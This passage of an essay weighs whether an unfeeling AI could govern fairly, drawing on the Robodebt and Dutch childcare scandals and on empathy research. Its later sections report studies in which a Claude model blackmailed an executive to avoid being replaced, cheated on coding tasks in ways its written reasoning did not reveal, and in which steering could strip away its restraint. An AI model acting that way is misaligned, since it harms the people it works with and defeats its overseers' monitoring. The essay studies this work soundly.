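The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only annual figures, so the scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight. Suppose a woman had no income for six months and claimed unemployment benefit, then found a job that paid A$2,000 a fortnight. She earned A$26,000 that year. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while she was on benefit. If she couldn't prove otherwise with payslips, sometimes from years before, she received a bill.

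In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded that money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland who led a royal commission into Robodebt, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. Two of her witnesses were mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

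The commission blamed ministers and officials more than the software. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would be unlawful, but the proposal to the cabinet left this out. In 2016 the minister in charge, Alan Tudge, warned on television that the government would track down people with debts and that they might go to prison. Colleen Taylor, an official who worked on these cases, told her superiors in 2017 that the debts were wrong, but they carried on. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled several times that year that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against his rulings or apply them to anyone else.

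### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the harm came from a rule that the courts had approved. The Dutch government pays most of the cost of childcare for working parents, who pay the rest. For years, the tax authority read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any of the money. A mother who had received €12,000 and was missing receipts for €400 could have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld this reading.

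Officials also treated parents as frauds on thin evidence. After news reports in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were claiming Dutch benefits, politicians demanded a tougher approach, and a special team began to investigate whole childcare agencies. It stopped payments to hundreds of families because it suspected the agency they used. The authority refused payment plans to many parents whom it accused of acting intentionally or with gross negligence, so some lost their homes.

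In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee led by Chris van Dam blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. The government resigned a month later. At the time, officials thought about 26,000 parents had suffered. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

This case also involved an algorithm, which was trained on past applications to predict which new ones were most likely to contain errors. It treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. But the algorithm only selected applications for officials to examine, while people wrote and enforced the all-or-nothing rule.

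Some of those people knew it was wrong. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted reprehensibly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. In October 2019 the Council of State changed its mind and ruled that the law allowed smaller repayments. Parliament hadn't changed the wording behind the harsh rulings, so the judges could have read it this way years earlier.

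### How much of the harm came from automation?

Without automation, Australian clerks who used the same averaging would have produced the same kind of false debts, but far fewer. Before Robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 cases a year and often asked employers for the missing figures. At its peak, the scheme started that many in a week. Automation therefore turned an unlawful shortcut into a disaster and removed the officials who might have noticed. In the Netherlands, removing the algorithm would have changed which parents officials suspected, but the parents they investigated would have owed just as much.

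The two cases have opposite implications for a formalist AI judge. In Australia, averaging was unlawful, so a judge who applied the law strictly would have rejected every debt based on it, even while feeling nothing for the claimants. In the Netherlands, the highest court had interpreted the law against the parents, so a model that followed precedent as faithfully as GPT-5 did might have ruled against them until the court changed its interpretation.

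Both scandals also suggest that people's ability to feel does not reliably prevent this sort of harm. Thousands of officials, several ministers and many judges took part, and presumably most of them would have helped a crying neighbour. Many never met the people who owed the money, and those who did often believed that the law gave them no choice. Anger at cheats, which is also a feeling, helped to produce the harsh policies in both countries.

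Compassion did achieve something. Taylor, Carney and Palmen could all tell that something was wrong, and concern for claimants seems to have been part of why at least Taylor spoke up. Palmen and Carney also had a purely legal case, which a machine could have made. None of the three had the power to make their superiors act. A government that replaced such people with software would lose their objections, unless it designed the software to raise objections too.

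### Hardship clauses and appeals

A legislature can try to write compassion into the rules. A *hardship clause* allows officials to depart from a rule when it would have unintended harsh effects. The Dutch benefits law had no general hardship clause until parliament added one in 2020. Under such a clause, an official could have asked the mother in the example to repay €400.

The clause permits an official to help but doesn't make her want to. Australian law already let officials waive a debt in special circumstances, though financial hardship alone was not enough. That was little use to people whose debts didn't exist, since an official who believed the computer saw nothing to correct. A clause that leaves a lot to the official's judgement also brings back the problem of the father and the killer, because likeable claimants will get more out of it than unlikeable ones in the same trouble.

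Lawmakers can avoid some of this by replacing discretion with fixed limits. For example, they could forbid the government to reclaim more than it overpaid, or to take so much each month that a family cannot pay its rent. A machine could apply these limits to everyone, including people who never ask, and might do so better than a compassionate official, who can help only the claimants she hears about. But lawmakers can set limits only for hardships they foresee, so these limits cannot replace equity, which addresses unforeseen ones.

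Appeals are supposed to catch the remaining mistakes. They don't require the first decision-maker to care, because the person harmed has good reason to complain. This worked for the people whose cases Carney heard, but most people paid without appealing because they trusted the government's figures or couldn't face the paperwork. The law also let the department keep the policy after losing individual cases. A better system would require an agency that loses on a point of law either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone it affects. It would also bar the agency from collecting money until someone had checked the debt, much as *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires a hearing before officials cut off benefits.

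With these safeguards, an agency whose staff or software felt nothing could have avoided most of the harm in both countries. But the people the safeguards protect are often poor and unpopular, and a minister who doesn't care about those people may see a tribunal that keeps ruling in their favour as an expense to cut.

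## Would people accept decisions from a machine that cannot feel?

People may reject an unfeeling agency's decisions even if it has good safeguards. Experiments have repeatedly found that people would rather have a human decide. The reasons are less clear, but the machine's lack of feeling seems to be only part of the explanation.

### Why acceptance matters

Governments depend on most people obeying most rules without force. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites a long line of psychological research suggesting that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. Litigants who feel fairly treated are also more likely to accept a court's ruling. A tenant who thinks a housing agency treated her fairly may put up with another year on the waiting list. If she thinks it cheated her, she may appeal, lie on the next form or vote for a party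 that promises to close the agency. If enough tenants do the same, even a very accurate agency will become slow and expensive, and may not survive the next election.

People can also accept decisions too easily. Many Australians paid false Robodebt bills because they trusted the government's computer-generated figures.

Acceptance doesn't give a ruler the right to rule. Many subjects of Europe's absolute monarchs believed that God had appointed their kings, but few philosophers now think this belief gave the kings any authority. On Joseph Raz's account, acceptance matters indirectly, because an authority can't help people act better if everyone ignores it. Niko Kolodny argues that citizens need an equal say in decisions, even if they are content with the results.

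### The aversion to machines making moral decisions

The best-known evidence is in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), which reports nine studies of online participants, mostly from the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, people read about either a human or a machine with a life-changing decision to make. They then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it was appropriate for this decision-maker to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it "should be forbidden from making these decisions". Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a single score, with higher numbers meaning that people found the decision-maker more acceptable.

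| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People preferred the human even when they knew how the decision had turned out, so they weren't just assuming that the machine would get things wrong. A machine whose decision cured the child scored slightly lower than a doctor whose decision killed him, although different participants rated the two.

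In the failed surgery and drone strike scenarios, participants read that the human had a great capacity for compassion and that the machine had none. This wording could have suggested the empathy objection to them. But when Bigman and Gray repeated the drone study without it, the gap was nearly as large.

Bigman and Gray also asked participants what kind of mind they thought the decision-maker had. The questions covered *agency*, the ability to think, plan and communicate, and *experience*, the ability to feel things such as pain and fear. Machines scored well below humans on agency and close to the minimum on experience. Bigman and Gray then estimated how much of the aversion these beliefs explained. In the parole study, both beliefs mattered, but doubts about the machine's ability to think had about four times the effect of doubts about its ability to feel. Doubts about feeling had the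 larger effect in the failed surgery and the drone strike, and no clear effect in the successful surgery.

Such estimates can't show that a belief *causes* the aversion, because something else might produce both. A better test is to change the belief. In one study, some participants heard the medical machine describe its emotions in an expressive voice, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive voice raised ratings of the machine's capacity for experience from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that some people found a machine with feelings creepy, and that this cancelled out any benefit. But a rating of 1.95 is still low. Most participants apparently didn't believe the machine, so the study is weak evidence of how they would treat a machine they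 thought could feel.

Feeling made a difference when the decision-maker was human. An officer ordering a drone strike scored 3.24 when the text described him as high in experience (the capacity to feel) and 2.76 when it described him as low. Even the lower score was well above the machine's average of 1.90 in a similar study, so some of the aversion to machines must come from something other than their lack of feeling.

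### What reduces the aversion

Bigman and Gray found that people were much more willing to let a machine advise than decide. When asked who should decide about the child's surgery, 64 out of 100 chose a doctor advised by the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the machine alone.

A better record also helped, but only when people compared the machine directly with a doctor. When participants read that each had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent chose the machine, but 72 per cent chose it when its rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75. Other participants rated either the doctor or the machine alone, after reading that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average. They found a machine with a 95 per cent success rate no more acceptable than a machine with a 75 per cent rate.

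These choices count against the view that the public supports the authority version of the empathy objection, which holds that a machine has no right to decide however well it performs. Most people who saw figures showing that the machine would do better were willing to let it decide. The 28 per cent who kept the doctor may have held something like the authority version, or they may not have believed the figures.

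People may also expect a machine to have different values from a human's. Across four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett found in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones and distrust utilitarian advisers. Someone who fears that a machine would sacrifice her to help a greater number of people is worried about its decisions, and she might have the same worry about a human with utilitarian views.

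### Prison sentences without emotion

Some people think an unfeeling judge would be an improvement. In *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked 320 people to rate two uses of AI, planning meals and setting a prison sentence. They varied several details, including whether the AI made the final decision or only advised a human, and invited participants to explain their ratings.

One participant thought that a defendant "might get a reliably fair outcome" from an AI, whereas a judge might be severe or lenient depending on his feelings. Another wrote that "AI is not capable of empathy and that needs to be a factor". A third expected a fair sentence from the AI but disliked having no way to appeal to a judge for leniency. Nobody mentioned empathy when discussing the meal plans. Ashoori and Weisz don't say how many people took each side, so we can't tell which view is more common.

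On average, participants trusted the process about equally whether the AI decided (2.2 out of 4) or a human did (2.3). This doesn't necessarily contradict Bigman and Gray, because the human in this study always had advice from an AI, and the averages include the meal plans. Participants' trust depended more on openness than on who decided. It rose from 2.0 to 2.4 when they learned that information about the AI's training and testing would be available, and from 2.1 to 2.4 when people could examine how the AI reached its decisions.

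### Does a hearing make a robot court seem fair?

Chen and colleagues tested whether the ordinary features of a fair trial would make an AI judge seem fairer. In 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a short sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version, but the story varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed the facts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair.

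The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. In 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people, and the gap was 0.58 points. In the first experiment, they did not find a larger gap for the manslaughter sentence, where a judge has to weigh John's character and state of mind, than for the camera refund. If people mainly wanted a judge who could feel, one might expect the gap to be largest for the manslaughter sentence.

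In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. One might expect people to dismiss this as a sham, but it made the process seem fairer. The results of the second experiment imply these average ratings:

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| AI judge | 4.08 | 4.30 |

When both judges gave a hearing, the gap between human and AI therefore did not narrow, because the hearing helped the human at least as much. The gap narrowed when only the AI gave John a hearing, but the human still scored higher. An AI judge matched a human one only if the AI offered both a hearing and a decision that people could follow, and the human offered neither. Many real decisions are made by people who give no hearing and no clear explanation. A claimant whose benefits stop after a clerk glances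 at the file might well prefer an AI that listens and explains.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the causes of the gap. Beliefs about the judge's accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of it, and beliefs about whether the judge had considered all the facts for 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for only 12 per cent, and about whether John felt he had a voice for 2 per cent. The researchers admit that these estimates rest on strong assumptions. The estimates also leave out the central claim of the empathy objection. Understanding John's perspective is cognitive empathy, and participants were not asked whether the judge cared what happened to him.

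All three studies predate today's large language models. Participants imagined "an autonomous statistics-based computer system" or an algorithm that forecasts crime, not a system that could question John about his family and reply to what he said. They were also judging other people's cases. Someone who has just lost her own case may see the judge differently, whether human or machine.

### Kind words from a machine

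Newer experiments have used large language models, but they deal with comfort, not official decisions. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply written by an AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The benefit shrank if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

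The AI label lowered ratings mainly for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, found a similar pattern with 272 people and a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The label clearly reduced people's belief that the writer shared their feelings and cared, but had no statistically significant effect on their belief that the writer understood them. People seem more willing to believe that a machine understands them than that it feels for them. The overall effect was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original study, so it persisted with the newer model.

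People can still get something from a machine's sympathy despite the discount. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people rate AI's wording as more empathic than humans', but that labelling it as AI lowers the rating. The two effects may roughly cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people who received accurately labelled replies felt equally heard by humans and AI. But *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people given a choice still tend to choose a human, even in studies where they rate the AI's replies higher.

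*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues that expressions of empathy from AI could do a lot of good. The team includes Paul Bloom, who has criticised human empathy, and Daryl Cameron, who has disputed those criticisms. They set aside whether AI has real empathy and ask how its words affect the people who read them. A chatbot doesn't get tired or avoid strangers, and people often tell machines things they would be embarrassed to tell a person. When the team gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic psychology experiments, it expressed sympathy equally for different groups and declined to put the person it was sympathising with ahead of others. Many participants in Daniel Batson's experiment with the sick child in the queue did worse, but the ChatGPT tests were informal and covered only one chatbot.

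Inzlicht and colleagues also see dangers. They think it is dishonest to hide that a message comes from an AI. People may feel most cared for when someone makes an effort for them in particular, and a machine that sympathises with everyone cannot offer that. An AI's expressions of empathy could also lead people to put its makers' interests ahead of their own.

Manipulation is a greater danger when the AI works for a government. A kindly worded letter could help a man understand why he lost his benefits and how to appeal. It could also make him feel so well treated that he doesn't appeal a wrong decision. If Robodebt's demands had been worded more kindly, more people might have paid money they didn't owe.

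### AI compared with whom?

People's answers to surveys about AI in government also depend on what they compare it with. In 2019, IE University in Spain asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions on running their country, and about a quarter were in favour. In 2021, it asked people about having fewer members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, and 51 per cent of Europeans were in favour. Support was 66 per cent among Spaniards, but 69 per cent of Britons were against.

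The two surveys covered different people in different years, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But the second question offered people fewer politicians, so someone who dislikes politicians could say yes without thinking highly of AI. The first question let people imagine any government they liked as the alternative. Similarly, success rates changed the answers of Bigman and Gray's participants only when the doctor and the machine were compared side by side.

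Both surveys came before ChatGPT, and neither asked about handing permanent power to an AI, which critics describe as extremely unpopular. Its unpopularity doesn't show that the public accepts the empathy objection, because people might be just as unwilling to give that power to an AI that loved them. Pollsters could test this by describing two AIs, one with feelings and one without, and asking whether people would let each one rule if they could never remove it.

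## Do current AI systems have anything that does the work of empathy?

Participants in those experiments thought machines feel almost nothing, and some doubted that a machine could understand a person's point of view. That description may only partly fit today's large language models. Empathy can help an official notice that someone is suffering, understand what that person is going through, and give the suffering proper weight in her decision, and it can move her to do something about it. A model might do one of these four jobs well without feeling anything and still do another badly.

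### Noticing suffering

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six language models to analyse moral dilemmas, then had 590 people compare the models' answers with one another and with answers from members of the public. On twelve dilemmas from earlier research, four of the models did better than the human writers at identifying the morally relevant facts, and none did significantly worse, even though the researchers had chosen the best of at least four human answers for each dilemma.

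But readers of a published dilemma have little to notice for themselves, because nearly every detail is there for a moral reason. So the researchers wrote twelve new scenarios that buried the important facts among unimportant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people. A benefits file is more like these scenarios, because a claimant may write two pages about her broken boiler and mention only in passing that she has stopped buying insulin.

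Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic, although Lazar also worked on the earlier study. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. Three leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had scored about 70 per cent against these checklists with their ordinary answers. When asked to write their own checklists, the same models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points and added many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

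So models seem able to identify what could matter in a dilemma. This is weaker evidence that a model would raise the right point without being asked, as an official must. Even a model small enough to run on a phone covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points with its checklist, but its ordinary answers scored only 54 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also didn't test whether newer models can find facts buried in irrelevant detail, which older models had failed to do.

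### Understanding what people feel

The evidence on cognitive empathy is much stronger. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave six models five psychological tests of how well people understand and manage emotions. One question describes a man whose unpleasant supervisor leaves the company and asks what he is most likely to feel; the correct answer is relief. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original studies of the tests.

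| What the test asks for | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion that someone in a short story is most likely to feel | 78% | 60% |
| The two emotions that someone in a longer story is feeling | 85% | 67% |
| The most effective action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% |
| The most helpful thoughts when you are upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| The best response to a colleague or client who is upset | 75% | 45% |

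The models may have seen some answers in training, because the questions for several of the tests are online. But their lead was just as large on the test of helpful thoughts, whose questions are copyrighted. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, which 467 people found about as hard overall as the originals. This means it had learned more than a list of answers.

However, the test of helpful thoughts measures something different in a model than in a person. Test-takers say what they would think if, for example, their boss criticised them after they had finished an important project. A person has to remember the healthy response while irritated, whereas a model only has to know which response is healthy. The human test-takers were also mostly students or university staff. Experts or psychological theories had defined the correct answers, but a real claimant may hide her distress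 or feel something that no theory predicts.

Even so, it is now hard to argue that a machine cannot work out what people feel from a written description. The models in this study date from the winter of 2024–25, and their successors are far more capable in general. But understanding how someone feels doesn't guarantee kindness, as the taxi driver who tripled the stranded man's fare shows.

### Giving suffering its due weight

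Defenders of AI government often assume that a machine without feeling would be impartial. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested this by giving 16 models versions of the experiment in which people read about either Rokia or millions of hungry children. Each model had an imaginary $5 and could donate any whole number of dollars. These are some of the average donations:

| Model | One identified victim | Victims described by statistics |
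|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 |

Across all 16 models, the identified victim received $4.06 on average and the statistical victims $3.79. Some models therefore favour identified victims, although they may feel nothing for them. Their preference may even be stronger than people's, since a large replication of the human experiment found no effect. They may have learned it from charity appeals in their training text, which often tell the story of a single child.

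Asking the models to reason step by step made the bias nearly three times as large. It reliably disappeared only when Raiyan told them to think about lives saved per dollar. Paul Bloom's advice to rely on reason may therefore need to specify what to reason about, at least for machines.

Raiyan also argues that training a model to follow instructions and be helpful amplifies the bias. Raiyan compared two versions of Llama 3 70B, one with this training and one without, and the standardised effect was about three times as large in the trained version. But the gap in dollars was only slightly larger, at 99 cents instead of 86. The standardised effect grew mainly because the trained model's answers varied less. Raiyan's finding that models ignore the number of victims is a less serious criticism than it sounds, because five dollars buys the same amount of food whether a hundred people are hungry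 or three million.

Raiyan found only a marginal tendency to favour victims from culturally closer places, but other studies have found larger differences between nationalities. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and used the choices to calculate how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o valued American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It also valued the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. An American company made GPT-4o, so a bias towards its makers' compatriots would not explain how it ranked nationalities.

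These values partly depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices within tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad priorities stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A model that treated one foreign life as worth two others while writing a news article might treat it as worth five while writing an essay. An inspector who tested an AI official with plain questions could therefore miss a bias that appeared only when the official drafted letters to claimants.

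Models have other biases that would matter in a court or a benefits office. In the war-crimes experiment, some newer models favoured a sympathetic defendant. According to *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models also rate people as morally better if someone has wronged them, and this effect is generally at least as strong as it is in humans. On a nine-point scale, the difference ranged from 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.1, close to the human figure, to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models strongly preferred themselves once researchers told them which model they were. This bias could affect a dispute between a citizen and the company that supplies the AI judge.

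A single model's bias could also do more damage than one official's. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that today's models are more alike in their values than the people in any human population. A claimant who meets a prejudiced clerk may get a fairer one on appeal, but if a biased model decides the claim and the same model or a similar one decides the appeal, it may make the same mistake.

An unfeeling machine is therefore not automatically impartial, but it is much easier to test than a person. Raiyan ran almost 52,000 trials. A government could give a machine the same benefits claim a thousand times, changing only the claimant's nationality, but a human official would notice the repetition.

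### Being moved to act

An official can notice suffering, understand it and agree that it matters, and still do nothing. Whether anything in a model functions as a motive to help is harder to test, because a model that describes the kind thing to do may act differently when it is pursuing a goal.

More reasoning doesn't seem to give models the motive to help others. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado had models play games in which a group does best if everyone contributes but each player gains by holding back. Models that reason at length before answering cooperated less than models that don't. This is some evidence against expecting better reasoning to bring more concern for others, though it doesn't prove that reasoning makes models selfish, since they may have treated winning as the point of the game.

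*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about what drives a model's behavior. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model turns the text it reads and writes into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and uses them to predict the next word. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to particular emotions.

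1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each word, Claude wrote about 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion, without using the word itself.
3. The researchers recorded Claude's activations on the stories and averaged them for each emotion.
4. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

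This produces an *emotion vector* for each emotion, a direction in the model's activations that represents it. The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active. Claude was responding to the danger even though the user sounded cheerful, which is close to what we mean when we say an official notices that someone is in danger.

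To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to Claude's activations or subtracted them while it worked. In one scenario, Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Claude blackmailed him 22 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, and fell to zero when they weakened it or strengthened the "calm" vector. They used an early version of the model because the released version identified the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

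Strengthening "desperate" also made Claude cheat more on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time with "desperate" weakened and about 70 per cent with it strengthened. In one case, its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so a supervisor who read only the text would have missed the cause.

Two other results resemble what empathy does in people. Weakening the "nervous" vector made Claude blackmail more often, and with few moral reservations expressed. Something like unease seems to hold the model back, as it may hold back a person about to do something cruel. And when a user asked how to get young, low-income players to spend more on a mobile game, the "angry" vector was active as Claude listed the ways this could hurt them, and Claude refused. This looks like anger on behalf of people who weren't in the conversation. But the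 researchers didn't strengthen or weaken the "angry" vector here, so we don't know whether it contributed to the refusal.

Experiments with Claude's "loving" vector suggest that making an AI official more caring may not make it fairer. The vector becomes more active when Claude starts replying to a user, whatever emotion the user has expressed. When the researchers strengthened it, Claude told a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters that he had "a profound gift". When they weakened it, Claude rejected the idea more bluntly than usual. Like the people who moved Sheri Summers up the queue, a model with a stronger "loving" vector favours the person it is dealing with over other considerations, including the truth.

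### Why emotion vectors don't show feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns *functional emotions* and say they don't imply any experience. An emotion vector represents the idea of an emotion, and the same vector becomes active whether the text concerns Claude, the user or a character in a story. A novelist can likewise keep track of a widow's grief without being bereaved. The researchers also say their method could find patterns for hunger and physical soreness, though Claude has no body.

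The vectors' effects on behaviour don't settle the matter either. A chess program's estimate of the danger to its king changes which move it plays, but few people think the program is afraid.

The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state and didn't find one. The vectors tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, whereas someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. This is weaker evidence against feeling than it seems, because a language model has access to everything earlier in the conversation and so may not need to keep a mood going the way a brain does.

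### Imitation or function?

Some philosophers think that a system without experience or interests can only imitate empathy. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that ChatGPT lacks emotions, beliefs, needs, interests and values, and so has no real point of view. She concludes that we cannot empathise with it, because empathising with someone means taking up their perspective. If she is right, it is hard to see how ChatGPT could empathise with us either, even when it writes that it is sorry for someone's loss.

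In *Computer says "No"*, Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue that empathy requires both identifying an emotion and sharing it, that no AI system can do either, and that chatbots' empathetic replies are "only performative". Schlegel and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the claim that AI cannot identify emotions, but it may still be true that AI cannot share them. The results also don't resolve Curry and Cercas Curry's practical worry that a chatbot will soothe people who have good reason to be angry, as a benefits office would if it calmed claimants without correcting its mistakes.

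The opposing view is that government needs what empathy does, whether or not anyone feels it.

1. Officials' empathy protects people because it leads officials to notice suffering, understand it, give it weight and act on it.
2. Something that did all this as reliably would protect people equally well.
3. So a machine that did it would not need to feel.

Curry and Cercas Curry come close to this view themselves when they suggest that, if Bloom is right about empathy, conversational AI might aim at rational compassion instead of imitating people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position. It says that if moral competence in the strong sense requires motivation and concern for others, current models lack it, but researchers can still study how models use moral information.

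Which view matters depends on the version of the empathy objection. Someone who holds the authority version can accept every result about behaviour and still say that a ruler must really feel. The judgement and restraint versions are about what a ruler does, so the functional view is enough to answer them if the machine is reliable. Current models aren't yet reliable enough. They understand written descriptions of feelings very well, but the weight they give a life can change with the task, and a small change to their activations can make a mostly honest assistant commit blackmail.

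Nobody knows whether any current AI system is conscious. Scientists disagree even about what makes a brain conscious. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence either way, because it learned to talk about feelings from text that people wrote. Sofroniew and colleagues leave the question open.

For the functional view, it matters more who can change these patterns. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring a model for very strong activity in vectors such as "desperate" or "angry" and sending those cases to a human. Nobody can monitor a human minister this way. But anyone with the same access to an AI official could also weaken its "nervous" vector before giving it an order it might otherwise refuse.

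## Should an AI with power be built to feel?

Researchers can already adjust an AI model's emotion vectors, so the developers of an AI with serious power may have to choose what kind of concern to build into it. Some researchers think a powerful AI will be dangerous unless it cares about people, and Geoffrey Hinton wants it to care as a mother does. There are also good reasons not to copy human feeling.

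### Byrnes's argument for social drives

Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) wrote in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* that "all machines by default are psychopaths". They thought a safe AI would need empathy modelled on the human brain, but they offered little support for the claim about machines. Steven Byrnes gives an argument for it in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human.

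1. A superintelligent AI could run a company for years or invent a new science. It couldn't do this by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. In practice there are only two explanations. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that will produce them.
3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence would have to search.
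4. An AI that searches for any means to its ends will lie, steal or let people die whenever that helps, unless its designers prevent it.
5. Nobody yet knows how to prevent it.
6. So a superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone invents a method first.

Step 4 depends on how a search treats its goal. An AI with the goal of making people happy might drug them by force, and one that loses points for lying might learn only to avoid getting caught. Programmers have seen small versions of this for years. In one case, a program that earned points in a boat-racing game by hitting targets kept circling the same ones and never finished the race.

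Humans also want things and make plans, but most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes credits the social instincts that evolution gave us, and he hopes programmers will work out how to give AI something similar. He values these instincts because they prevent ruthlessness. He says he would in principle be happy with a ruthless AI as emperor of the universe if it created a wonderful future for everyone, but he thinks any attempt to build one would be extremely dangerous. His argument therefore supports the restraint version of the empathy objection, not the authority version.

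The obvious objection is that large language models are capable and mostly not ruthless. Byrnes agrees that this is true of them, and explains that they learned by imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless either. But he doesn't expect this to last. He thinks either another kind of AI will overtake language models, or developers will push them beyond human knowledge by making them search for whatever works.

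A commenter on the post suggested that a model that starts by imitating people might keep human-like aims while it learns to pursue them better. A scientist can spend thirty years getting better at finding a cure without becoming willing to kill for it. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of models in a sealed box for thousands of years. To develop new sciences, they would need some test of which ideas to keep, and he thinks that test would eventually shape them far more than the human text they started from.

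Humanity has been through something like the box without losing its compassion. But each new baby inherits social instincts, whereas further training could wear away whatever concern a model picked up from human text. This supports Byrnes's view that developers need to build in some concern that later training won't erase, though it doesn't show that the concern must disappear if they fail. His step 3 also looks weaker than it did in February, because AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that people had been unable to prove for decades. Either imitation goes further than he thought, or the leading models already do a lot of searching and are still much less ruthless than step 4 would suggest.

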